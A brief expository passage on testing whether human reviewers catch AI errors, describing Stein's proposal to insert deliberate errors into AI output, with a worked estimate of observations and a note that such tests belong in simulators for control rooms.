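Organizations could also measure acceptance during normal work. Stein recommends blind tests in which managers insert errors into an AI's output and record how many the reviewers detect. If 20 reviewers each handle 5,000 recommendations a year and one in 500 contains an inserted error, the organization would get 200 observations. If the AI itself is wrong once in 1,000 cases, the inserted errors would triple the number of errors reviewers see and might make them more careful than usual. Stein proposes this test for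 reviews of safety documents, where someone can withdraw an inserted error before it does harm. In a control room, an operator might act on an inserted error within seconds, so the test belongs in a simulator.
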